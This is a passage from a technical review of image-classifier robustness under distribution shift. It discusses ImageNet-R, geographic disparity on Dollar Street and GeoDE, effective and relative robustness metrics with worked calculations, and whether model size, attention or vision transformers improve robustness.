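A second experiment suggests that the large gain depended on how the team divided the data. Basart repeated the test with a deeper network, ResNet-101, and a different split that used all the eligible training images and took the test sets from the validation images. Pretraining now lowered the score on unworn clothes from 60.7 to 59.2. It barely changed the average over the eight shifted sets (57.5 without pretraining, 57.3 with it), although it still raised the in-distribution score by two points. A form of self-attention gave the best shifted average, 59.1, though a different form had hardly helped in the first experiment. Each score seems to come from a single training run, so differences of a point or two between methods may not mean much.

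### Labels and scores that do not fit

The paper's text and results table disagree about the viewpoints. According to the text, the training images show clothes from the side or back, and one of the shifted sets shows them from the front. But the table has no column for front views and has one labeled "Side/Back". Either that column is mislabeled and contains the front-view results, or the text is wrong and the models were trained on front views.

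The table of set sizes has a similar problem. It names nine test sets (the in-distribution set and the eight shifted ones) but gives only eight sizes: 42,640, 7,440, 28,160, 10,360, 480, 11,040, 10,520 and 10,640. The 480 is fifth, so if the sizes follow the order of the names and one is missing, it belongs to either the set with large garments or the one with front views. With 13 types of clothing, a set of 480 images could have only a few examples of some types, but the average gives it the same weight as sets more than 20 times as large.

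Some of the scores are also hard to explain. A larger change should usually do more harm, but the ResNet-50 scored 48.7 at medium zoom and 73.3 at large zoom. Clothes that are barely hidden should be easier to recognize than half-hidden ones, yet the score fell from 77.6 at medium occlusion to 51.5 at slight or no occlusion. The simpler possibility is that the test sets contain different mixes of clothing, which would change the scores even if the shift itself did no harm, but the model may instead have come to depend on partly hidden clothes. A mislabeled column could explain the zoom result. The paper does not mention these unexpected scores or report how common each type of clothing is in each set.

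The comparison between methods on heavily hidden clothes avoids this problem, since all the models were tested on the same images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from the training images to imitate objects in the way, raised the score from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer, which has no obvious connection to hidden clothes, raised it to 43.2. Training did not make the model robust to changes in size either. The ResNet-50 scored only 39.4 on small garments, even though it had seen garments at many scales if it was trained with the standard procedure Basart describes, which crops the training images at random sizes.

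### Geographic shift since the storefronts

Later researchers have mostly studied geographic shift with photographs of household objects. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 existing models on two collections of photographs that people around the world took of their own surroundings. Dollar Street has about 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 images from six regions.

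GeoDE has a class called "storefront", but it cannot replace the lost test. *GeoDiv* (2026), a study of image generators, lists 1,085 storefronts from 14 countries in the part of GeoDE that it used, with none from the United States or France. The class also does not separate types of business, such as bakeries and banks.

Richards and colleagues first fitted a straight line for each test set, relating models' accuracy on that set to their accuracy on ImageNet. For every additional point on ImageNet, models gained 1.50 points on ImageNet-R, 1.37 on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.46 on ObjectNet, but only 0.53 on Dollar Street. A researcher who followed only the older test sets would therefore have overestimated how much better the models had become at recognizing household objects around the world. Part of the difference may come from the training data, since some of the best models trained on captioned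 pictures from the web, which probably included drawings.

They also measured disparity, the largest difference in a model's accuracy between any two regions. In both collections, models did best on images from Europe and worst on images from Africa. The disparity on Dollar Street averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17 points for the best version of CLIP. On GeoDE, the figures were 5 and 6.5 points. The disparity on Dollar Street more than tripled from the weakest model to the best ones. Better models were more accurate everywhere, but accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. GeoDE showed no such clear trend.

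The tripling may be less serious than it sounds, because a very weak model gets most images wrong in every region and so cannot have a large disparity. If accuracy doubles from 10% to 20% in one region and from 15% to 30% in another, the disparity doubles from 5 to 10 percentage points, although accuracy in the second region is still 1.5 times that in the first. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict a model's accuracy on shifted images without having any of them, reports a similar pattern on 1,600 Dollar Street images from households with monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841. The models it rates highest improve accuracy roughly in proportion for all groups, which adds more percentage points for richer households. For someone relying on a classifier in a poor household, the remaining errors matter more than the ratio, and they are still more common there.

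### Attempts to reduce the disparity

Richards and colleagues also tested five interventions on a ResNet-50, including several kinds of data augmentation. AugMix reduced the disparity on both collections, from 15.2 to 14.2 points on Dollar Street and from 5.0 to 3.1 on GeoDE. Each of the other four reduced it on one collection and increased it on the other. AugMix had also been the only method to lower the error on French storefronts. Because the two experiments used different images and measures, their agreement is some evidence that AugMix helps a little with geographic shift, though most of the problem remained in both.

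Larger models and larger training sets did not reduce the disparity either, although the results varied too much to show a trend. A likely reason is that collecting more pictures from the web mostly adds pictures of the same places. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) studied the captions of 20 common things, such as houses and roads, in three large training collections. In Re-LAION2B-en, 15 countries accounted for 77.2% of the captions that named a location. Twelve of the top 15 countries were the same in all three collections. Many captions do not mention a place, and Re-LAION2B-en is in English, so the true distribution of the pictures may be different.

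Training on images from the missing places worked much better. Richards and colleagues took a vision transformer (a network built mainly from self-attention layers) already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on part of Dollar Street. This layer turns the network's internal description of an image into class scores. On the rest of Dollar Street, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the disparity fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. These images were no longer out of distribution for the retrained model, so a large improvement was to be expected. GeoDE is a better test because none of its images were used for retraining. There, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the disparity fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

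Since the earlier layers did not change, the network must already have represented most of the Dollar Street objects well enough to tell them apart. Much of the improvement from retraining probably came from connecting those objects to the right class names. Names also cause problems when people in different places use different objects for the same task. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) argues that the usual object labels overlook cultural context and alternative uses, and instead groups household objects from different cultures by their function. Under ordinary labels, a model that doesn't call a sleeping mat a "bed" makes an error that adds to the disparity, even if it has recognized the mat correctly.

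## How robustness is scored

AugMix improved ResNet-50 on French storefronts, but about half of that gain also appeared on North American ones. How much of the gain counts as robustness depends on which of four scores researchers use, and these scores can rank the same models in different orders.

### Shifted accuracy and the gap

The simplest score is a model's accuracy on the shifted images, which is nearly all someone needs to know to choose a classifier for such images. As Taori and colleagues pointed out, however, it is a flawed measure of robustness because a model can also score well by being more accurate in general. They compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still 1 point more accurate on the shifted images, but they would like to call the first more robust because it lost only 5 points,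 while the second lost 14.

The gap is the out-of-distribution error minus the in-distribution error. Hendrycks and colleagues report it for every model they tested on ImageNet-R and use it to compare methods. For example, they note that self-attention increased the gap.

A model can also narrow its gap by getting worse on ordinary photographs, and a program that guesses at random has no gap. The gap also changes as models improve, even if nobody has tried to make them robust. The trends that Richards and colleagues measured imply that better models tend to have smaller gaps on renditions and larger ones on household objects.

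People classify the original ImageNet photographs and the new ones in ImageNetV2 about equally well, according to research that Taori and colleagues cite, so a perfectly robust classifier would have an accuracy gap of about zero between them. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it is unclear how small the gap could be because there are no human scores to compare.

### Effective and relative robustness

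Taori and colleagues compare a model with what an ordinary model of the same in-distribution accuracy would achieve. Write acc₁(*f*) for the accuracy of model *f* on ordinary test images, acc₂(*f*) for its accuracy on shifted ones, and β(*x*) for the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with in-distribution accuracy *x*. The effective robustness of *f* is then

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

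If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard test get 65% on the shifted one, a model that gets 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 5 points. Comparing gaps is a special case of this method, in which β(*x*) is *x* minus a constant. This assumes that every extra point on ordinary images should bring exactly one extra point on shifted images.

A high ρ does not guarantee a useful model. An intervention may lower both accuracies and still raise ρ, provided that the shifted accuracy falls by less than β predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a model *f′* that has had an intervention with the same model *f* without it:

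$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" argues that a useful intervention needs both positive effective robustness (ρ) and positive relative robustness (τ). If only τ were required, any change that improves a classifier in general would count as a robustness method, and if only ρ were required, some changes that make the classifier worse on every test would count too.

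### How to fit the baseline

Everything about ρ depends on β, which Taori and colleagues estimate separately for each shift:

1. They take only standard models, which learned from the usual ImageNet training photographs and nothing else, and which nobody modified for robustness.
2. They measure each model's accuracy on the shifted images and on ordinary photographs of the same classes.
3. They convert both accuracies to logits, where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).
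4. They fit a straight line to the results and convert its predictions back to accuracies.

With *w* and *b* for the slope and height of the line, and expit for the inverse of the logit, this gives

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each point of accuracy represents more progress. Halving the error from 20% to 10% raises the logit by 0.81, and halving it again to 5% raises it by 0.75, although accuracy rises by 10 points the first time and 5 the second. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best straight-line fits.

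Using standard models as the baseline affects the dispute with Hendrycks and colleagues over whether larger models are more robust. A larger network with ordinary training is itself a standard model, so it helps define the line and will normally have a ρ near zero. Larger models can therefore be more robust by shifted accuracy or the gap but not by ρ, even if both sides agree on the measurements.

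### The test of 204 models

Scoring all 204 models this way took about a billion predictions. Taori and colleagues describe 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 that were trained on much more data than usual. These numbers add up to only 194, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Most of the 213 test conditions are synthetic. The seven natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two of the video tests use single frames as ordinary pictures. The other two use up to 20 similar neighboring frames and count the model as wrong if it misclassifies any of them.

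On the single-picture tests, ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well. The share of variation explained by the line, *r*², was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for both ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames, and 0.83 for the YTBB-Robust frames, whose categories do not match ImageNet's well. Most models with a robustness intervention lay close to the standard models' line. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on extra data, and even those gained little. On ImageNetV2, the highest ρ was 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images had a ρ of −0.23.

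Values this small need to be compared with the scatter among standard models, which have no intervention. On ImageNetV2, the standard model BN-Inception has a ρ of 1.0, and the ordinary ResNet-50 has −0.77. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), the most accurate model in the test, has a ρ of 1.1 after training on the same Google collection, so its result is hard to distinguish from the normal differences between networks.

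The results for neighboring video frames show why τ is necessary. Many of the tested networks had adversarial training, in which software slightly alters each training image in whatever way most misleads the network. Their average ρ on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 6.7 points, but the average τ of the ResNet-50 versions was −8.5. The adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy between frames than their ordinary scores would predict, but a ResNet-50 without adversarial training still classified more of the difficult frames correctly.

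The paper's main conclusion, that current interventions hardly help on natural shifts, rests on these seven shifts, none of which consists of renditions.

### A worked example with renditions

The error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues published for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-200 are enough to calculate all four scores. ResNet-50 classifies 92.1% of the ordinary photographs and 36.1% of the renditions correctly. ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same type, gets 93.2% and 41.3%. If these two models stand in for the standard models, the line through them has the slope

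$$w = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(0.413) - \mathrm{logit}(0.361)}{\mathrm{logit}(0.932) - \mathrm{logit}(0.921)} = \frac{-0.352 + 0.571}{2.618 - 2.456} \approx 1.356$$

and *b* is about −3.902. The model to score is a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, which gets 92.0% of the photographs and 46.8% of the renditions right. For that ordinary accuracy, the line predicts

$$\beta(0.920) = \mathrm{expit}(1.356 \times 2.442 - 3.902) = \mathrm{expit}(-0.590) \approx 0.357$$

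Its ρ is therefore 46.8 − 35.7 = 11.1 points. The table also includes a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. All values are percentages or percentage points, and τ is relative to the plain ResNet-50.

| Model | Photographs | Renditions | Gap | Expected on renditions | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 | 0 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2 | 41.3 | 51.9 | 41.3 | 0 | 5.2 |
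| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 35.7 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 | 8.2 | 23.2 | −4.7 |

The adversarially trained model has the smallest gap and by far the highest ρ, but the lowest accuracy of the four on renditions. Its gap is smaller than the unmodified ResNet-50's because adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17 points on photographs and only 5 on renditions.

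ResNet-152 also narrows the gap, by 4.1 points, and its τ is positive if the extra layers count as an intervention. Its ρ is zero only because the example uses it to define the baseline. DeepAugment with AugMix does well on all four scores. Its accuracy on photographs nearly matches ResNet-50's, so almost any reasonable baseline would lead to the same conclusion.

The high ρ for adversarial training is much less certain. The two ResNets differ by only 1.1 points on photographs, and the calculation extends the line through them to 17 points below the lower one. If ResNet-152 had scored 93.0% on photographs instead of 93.2%, the ρ for adversarial training would be 26.0, and if it had scored 93.4%, it would be 20.6. The ρ for DeepAugment with AugMix would stay at about 11 either way. Without the logit scale, the line would predict an impossible −45% accuracy on renditions for a model with 74.9%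 on photographs. Two points are enough to illustrate the method, but a real baseline needs many standard models that cover the whole range of accuracies.

### What Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-R

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own test after Hendrycks and colleagues released their paper. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has a ρ of 10.2 points when the line is fitted to the standard models in Taori and colleagues' test, which is close to the 11.1 points from the two-point line. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, has a ρ of 11.2 points with the same training.

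This result supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that a method can do much better than the trend for ordinary models, even though it uses the score their opponents designed. At least on ImageNet-R, an intervention that uses no additional photographs can raise accuracy far more than ordinary accuracy would predict. Hendrycks and colleagues had based their claim on the gap, which cannot establish it because the gap also changes along the trend.

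Taori and colleagues report that DeepAugment brought no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has a ρ of −0.08 on ImageNetV2, although the same training adds ten points on another natural shift.

The highest values on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points, came from models with extra training data. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures did very well, but others trained on Flickr pictures or the full ImageNet collection had values near or below zero. Taori and colleagues warn that the Instagram pictures may include renditions, and had asked the makers of those models for more information.

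Taori and colleagues also found that adversarial training clearly helped one model, which combines it with layers that remove noise from the network's internal description of an image. This model has a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7. Adversarial training in the worked example had a similar ρ, roughly 23.2, but its τ was negative. Taori and colleagues do not name the unmodified model they used to measure the τ of 5.7, which makes the gain harder to interpret.

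Which model ranks first also depends on the score used. Among models trained without extra data, the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R was 57.8%, from an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, a different adversarial method. Its ρ was only 7.5, because the underlying network was already very accurate. The noise-removing model had three times that ρ but was less accurate on ImageNet-R.

### The straight line in other datasets

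The case for effective robustness is much stronger if the straight line holds for classifiers in general, not just on ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbors, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. They plotted accuracy on a probit scale, which is very similar to the logit scale.

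For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on newly collected versions of it, the line explained more than 99% of the variation. It explained 98% for satellite images, where the shifted images come from later years and the score is accuracy in the worst region. Neither the type of model nor its settings made much difference. Training for longer, or on anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 images, moved a model along the line but not off it. This agrees with the earlier paper by Taori and colleagues, in which training on smaller parts of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not affect ρ.

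At least one of the trends described as precise is not very precise. For photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in new locations, the line explained 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models that were not.

Training on other data sometimes produced a different line. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, ImageNet pretraining raised both accuracies, but the models stayed on the old line. On the wildlife photographs, it moved them to a new line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows animals from many angles and that this helps with unfamiliar camera positions, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead.

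### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model. Suppose there are two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and each image is a list of *d* numbers. The images of each class form a round cloud with its center at *y*μ and a spread of σ. The shift moves the centers and changes the spread:

$$\mu' = a\mu + c\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = r\sigma$$

Here *a*, *c* and *r* are fixed numbers, and Δ is a random direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the class by the sign of the total. Write θ for the weights and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracy before the shift is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Substituting the new centers and spread gives

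$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{a}{r}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{c}{r\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Without the last term, this is a straight line on the probit scale with slope *a*/*r* for any weights. The last term measures how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. Two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. All linear classifiers, including bad ones, then lie close to the same line.

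Real images do not form round clouds, and Miller and colleagues present this model only as a starting point. But it helps to explain when a classifier could leave the line. Its weights must contain some information about Δ, which they may gain if the extra training data resembles the shifted images, as when a network is trained on thousands of cartoons. An augmentation designed to weaken texture bias might have a similar effect on renditions, although Miller and colleagues did not test this.

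### Where the line fails

Under the mathematical model, the line should also fail to hold if someone chooses the shift with particular classifiers in mind. ImageNet-A may be an example, since its makers chose photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored little better than chance on it, while for stronger models each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. They had to fit separate lines below and above ResNet-50, so a value of ρ on this test depends partly on which model its makers used to choose the photographs.

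Random noise also weakened the relation. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, the figure rose to 93%. Their mathematical model had predicted such an improvement.

The most serious exception is Camelyon17, a set of microscope images in which a classifier has to recognize tumor tissue. The shifted images come from a hospital that is not in the training set. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. No single value of β(0.95) describes such a range, so ρ would have little meaning on this dataset.

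### When better ordinary accuracy makes things worse

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report that some models even do better at the new hospital in Camelyon17 because they do worse at the old ones. They took ten copies of a network that differed only in the random start of their training, and retrained the last layer of each from ten new random starts, for one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 models. They trained 24,000 more with a method that pushes the models to rely on different features.

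Among models from the same original network, those with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals often had lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern was weak among the first 1,000 models, whose accuracies at the familiar hospitals hardly differed, and clear among the 24,000. In the larger group, as accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new one first rose and then fell, which suggests that the models eventually learned details specific to the familiar hospitals.

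An inverse relation can arise when a clue, such as the grass behind the cows, helps in one set of images and misleads in the other. If the training photographs also show camels on sand, and the shifted ones swap the two backgrounds, a model that relies more on the background will do better on the familiar images and worse on the shifted ones. Teney and colleagues found inverse relations in four of the five other datasets they tested, including Waterbirds, which researchers use to study this problem.

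They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because of how they selected models. When they pooled all ten original networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the inverse relation disappeared in their own data. Researchers often make a similar selection unintentionally when they save the version of a model with the best ordinary accuracy and discard the rest. If a less accurate version was better on the shifted images, neither ρ nor τ can show it, because nobody scores that version.

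This objection does not show that the baseline for ImageNet-R is wrong. On the ImageNet shifts that Taori and colleagues tested, standard models that did better on ImageNet also consistently did better on the shifted images. But the objection does mean that one has to plot the standard models for each new shift, preferably with versions from different stages of training, before calculating ρ.

### Comparing models with different training data

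The usual baseline also assumes that the ordinary test images resemble the models' training data. This is true for classifiers trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet already differs somewhat from the captioned web pictures used to train models such as CLIP.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem. Nicholas Carlini and Ludwig Schmidt worked on both this paper and the original definition of effective robustness. The study compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the ordinary test was made from YFCC pictures. Each group scored low on the kind of images the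 other was trained on, which lowered its predicted score on ImageNetV2 and made its actual score look better by comparison.

Their solution is to use both ordinary tests at once. With *x* and *y* for a model's accuracy on each, the baseline becomes a plane:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

This removed most of the apparent advantage of web-trained models on renditions. The table gives average effective robustness in percentage points for 37 models trained on ImageNet and 14 trained on LAION-15M, another collection of captioned pictures.

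| Test set | Training data | With one ordinary test | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | −9.5 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-R | LAION | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | LAION | 8.7 | −1.1 |

The ImageNet models have negative values in the one-test column because Shi and colleagues fitted their baselines to all the models, including 56 trained on mixtures of the two collections. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs only to standard ImageNet models, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable. On ImageNet-R, the single line explained 22% of the variation among the 107 models, and the plane explained 98%.

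Some of the improvement may come from the plane's ability to fit each group separately, because a plane is more flexible than a line and a model's two ordinary scores together indicate a good deal about its training data. Models that were not used in the fit provide stronger evidence. Ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION had an effective robustness of 39.8 points on ImageNet-R with the single ordinary test and 7.5 with both. On ImageNet-Sketch, the figure fell from 38.9 to −1.3. CLIP models trained on LAION and then retrained on ImageNet with a method called WiSE-FT kept a clear lead, with 7.4 points on ImageNet-R and 10.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these results, because WiSE-FT blends the network's parameters from before and after retraining, which makes the model's training distribution unclear.

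The corrected score measures less than many users want to know. LAION probably contains drawings and cartoons, so its ordinary test set may contain some as well. Adjusting for a model's accuracy on that set would then remove part of the skill that ImageNet-R is meant to measure. The web-trained models do classify more renditions correctly, and an effective robustness near zero means only that their accuracy on familiar images predicts this. Researchers also need to know what each model was trained on, so they can't use the method on models whose developers keep their data private.

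### Wrong labels can reverse the result

All these scores also depend on the labels being right. Guo calculated effective robustness on ImageNet-Hard twice, with the original labels and with corrected ones. Both times, 67 ordinary classifiers defined the line, and the models under test were 22 image-and-text models not trained specifically for ImageNet. Their average effective robustness was −3.7 points with the original labels, meaning they were less robust than expected, but 2.1 points with the corrected ones.

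ImageNet-Hard is an extreme case because it consists of images that CLIP got wrong, which puts models similar to CLIP at a disadvantage. The effect on ImageNet-R is probably much smaller. But the correction changed the average by 5.8 points, more than half of the 10.2 points that Taori and colleagues measured for DeepAugment with AugMix. It also considerably changed the ranking of individual models.

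## Testing whether larger models and different architectures help

Two of the four claims that Hendrycks and colleagues tested concern the network itself: that larger networks are more robust, and that networks with self-attention are more robust. It is easy to get a misleading result when testing either claim, because two published networks usually differ in their training as well as their architecture.

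### Larger convolutional networks

The team tested whether size helps by comparing smaller and larger networks of the same type on ImageNet-R. They used both ResNets and ResNeXts. A ResNeXt divides the filters in each layer into parallel groups. The label "32×8d" means 32 groups, each 8 channels wide, where a channel is the output of one filter. ResNet-152 has 60 million parameters, more than twice as many as ResNet-50. ResNeXt-50 has 25 million and ResNeXt-101 32×8d has 88 million.

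The table gives error rates and gaps in percentage points. The last column is effective robustness, ρ, based on the illustrative line through ResNet-50 and ResNet-152.

| Model | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.1 | 60.7 | 53.6 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 | 0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 7.1 | 62.3 | 55.2 | −2.1 |
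| ResNeXt-101 32×4d | 6.8 | 58.0 | 51.2 | 0.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 32×8d | 6.2 | 57.5 | 51.3 | −2.1 |

In both families, the largest network had an error rate on renditions about five percentage points lower than the smallest, and its gap was about four points smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore count larger model size among the interventions that help on ImageNet-R.

Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture brought little beyond higher ordinary accuracy, and they would read the same numbers differently. ResNeXt-101 32×8d classifies 93.8% of the photographs correctly. For that accuracy the line predicts 44.6% on renditions, and the network reached 42.5%. ResNeXt-50 was just as far below the line, so the additional 63 million parameters brought only the gain that the line predicts. On this reading, another change that raised ordinary accuracy by the same amount should work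 as well as increasing the model's size.

The values of ρ are also imprecise. Near 93% accuracy on photographs, the line's predicted accuracy on renditions rises by about five points for each additional point on photographs. ImageNet-200 has 10,000 photographs, so chance can move an error rate of 7% by about half a point either way, which changes the prediction for renditions by 2.5 points. None of the values in the last column is clearly different from zero.

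Large increases in model size also bring only small improvements on renditions. Going from ResNeXt-101 32×4d to the wider 32×8d version lowered the error by only half a percentage point. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) tested a much wider range of ResNet sizes, training the networks only on ImageNet. The smallest, with 23 million parameters, had an accuracy of 21.5% on ImageNet-R. The largest, with 965 million, about 42 times as many, reached 25.8%. These scores are lower than those reported by Hendrycks and colleagues, probably because the networks could choose among all 1,000 classes.

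### Attention modules in convolutional networks

Hendrycks and colleagues tested self-attention by adding one of two small modules to convolutional networks. The first, squeeze-and-excitation, averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through a small network, and uses the results to strengthen some channels and weaken others. The second, CBAM (convolutional block attention module), also weights the channels, then weights each position in the image. With these weights, one part of an image can influence how the network processes another.

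| Network and module | Error on photographs, without → with | Error on renditions, without → with | Gap, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CBAM | 7.9 → 7.0 | 63.9 → 63.2 | 56.0 → 56.2 |
| ResNet-101, squeeze-and-excitation | 7.1 → 6.7 | 60.7 → 61.0 | 53.6 → 54.3 |
| ResNet-152, squeeze-and-excitation | 6.8 → 6.6 | 58.7 → 60.0 | 51.9 → 53.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 32×4d, squeeze-and-excitation | 6.8 → 5.9 | 58.0 → 59.6 | 51.2 → 53.7 |

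All four networks with a module did better on photographs and had a wider gap between photographs and renditions. CBAM slightly reduced ResNet-50's error on renditions, but squeeze-and-excitation increased the error of all three networks that used it. The increase of 0.3 points for ResNet-101 could be due to chance, but the other two increases, 1.3 and 1.6 points, are too large for that.

Effective robustness supports the same conclusion as the gap. On the two-point line, the networks with a module are 2.3 to 5.9 points below the accuracy that their results on photographs predict. These results suggest that not every improvement on ordinary photographs carries over to renditions. The modules may learn from photographs to give more weight to channels that are less useful for drawings, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this. They also do not report whether the networks with and without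 a module had the same training, so the module may not be the only difference.

Paul and Chen (2021) are more favorable to attention. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, they compared ResNet-50 with seven convolutional networks that they list as using some form of attention, and concluded that it almost always helps. On ImageNet-R, five of the seven did better than ResNet-50's 25.3%, and the best reached 32.7%. The two that did worse were much smaller than ResNet-50. But the comparison cannot show what attention contributed, because the seven networks differ from ResNet-50 in many other ways and their ordinary accuracy is not included.

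### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its self-attention layers repeatedly update each list with information from all the other patches, giving more weight to those that seem relevant.

To find these weights, the network computes three new lists for each patch, called its query, key and value. With the queries, keys and values of all patches as the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d* for the length of a key, the output of the layer is

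$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

For every pair of patches, *QK*<sup>⊤</sup> contains a number that measures how well the query of one matches the key of the other. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Squeeze-and-excitation and CBAM do not compare pairs of positions in this way, so their poor results on ImageNet-R do not show whether transformers are more robust.

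Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared five vision transformers with five ResNets, all trained by other researchers. Each network was first trained on one of three collections: ImageNet's usual 1.3 million images, the 12.8 million of ImageNet-21K, or the 300 million of Google's JFT-300M. All were then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

For each collection, the table pairs a transformer with a ResNet of similar ordinary accuracy. In the names, B and L stand for the base and large transformers, "/16" is the patch width in pixels, and "x3" means the ResNet's layers are three times as wide as usual. Accuracies are in percent.

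| First training collection | Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 86 | 77.9 | 21.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101x1 | 45 | 78.0 | 23.0 |
| ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | 86 | 84.0 | 38.0 |
| ImageNet-21K | ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 84.1 | 34.0 |
| JFT-300M | ViT-L/16 | 307 | 87.1 | 65.3 |
| JFT-300M | ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 87.3 | 68.5 |

The transformer was clearly ahead in only one of the three pairs, the one trained on ImageNet-21K. Even with that training data, the best transformer and the best ResNet were less than one point apart on ImageNet-R (40.6% and 39.7%).

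Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that transformers are at least as robust as ResNets when they have enough training data. Their results fit this conclusion for networks of similar size. After training on JFT-300M, ViT-L/16 scored 65.3% on ImageNet-R, while ResNet-101x3, with 401 million parameters, scored 62.6%. But the transformer was also more accurate on ordinary photographs, and the ResNet that matched it there did better on renditions. These results suggest that transformers need fewer parameters to reach a given accuracy, but don't consistently do better on renditions than their accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict.

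The same study contains an exception to the claim that larger models are more robust. Among transformers trained only on ImageNet, the larger ViT-L/16 scored lower than ViT-B/16 on both ImageNet-R (17.9% versus 21.9%) and ordinary accuracy (76.5% versus 77.9%). The smallest ResNet nearly matched ViT-L/16 in ordinary accuracy, at 76.8%, but scored 3.6 points higher on ImageNet-R. Bhojanapalli and colleagues link the problem to the amount of training data. A convolutional network has a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together, whereas a transformer has to learn such regularities from its training images.

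### Shape and renditions

A common argument for transformers is that they depend less on texture. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this with 1,280 artificial images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counted how often a network named the shape. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, ViT-B/32 named the shape in 40.3% of the images and the smallest ResNet in 23.9%. Yet the transformer was slightly less accurate on ImageNet-R, at 20.2% against 21.5%.

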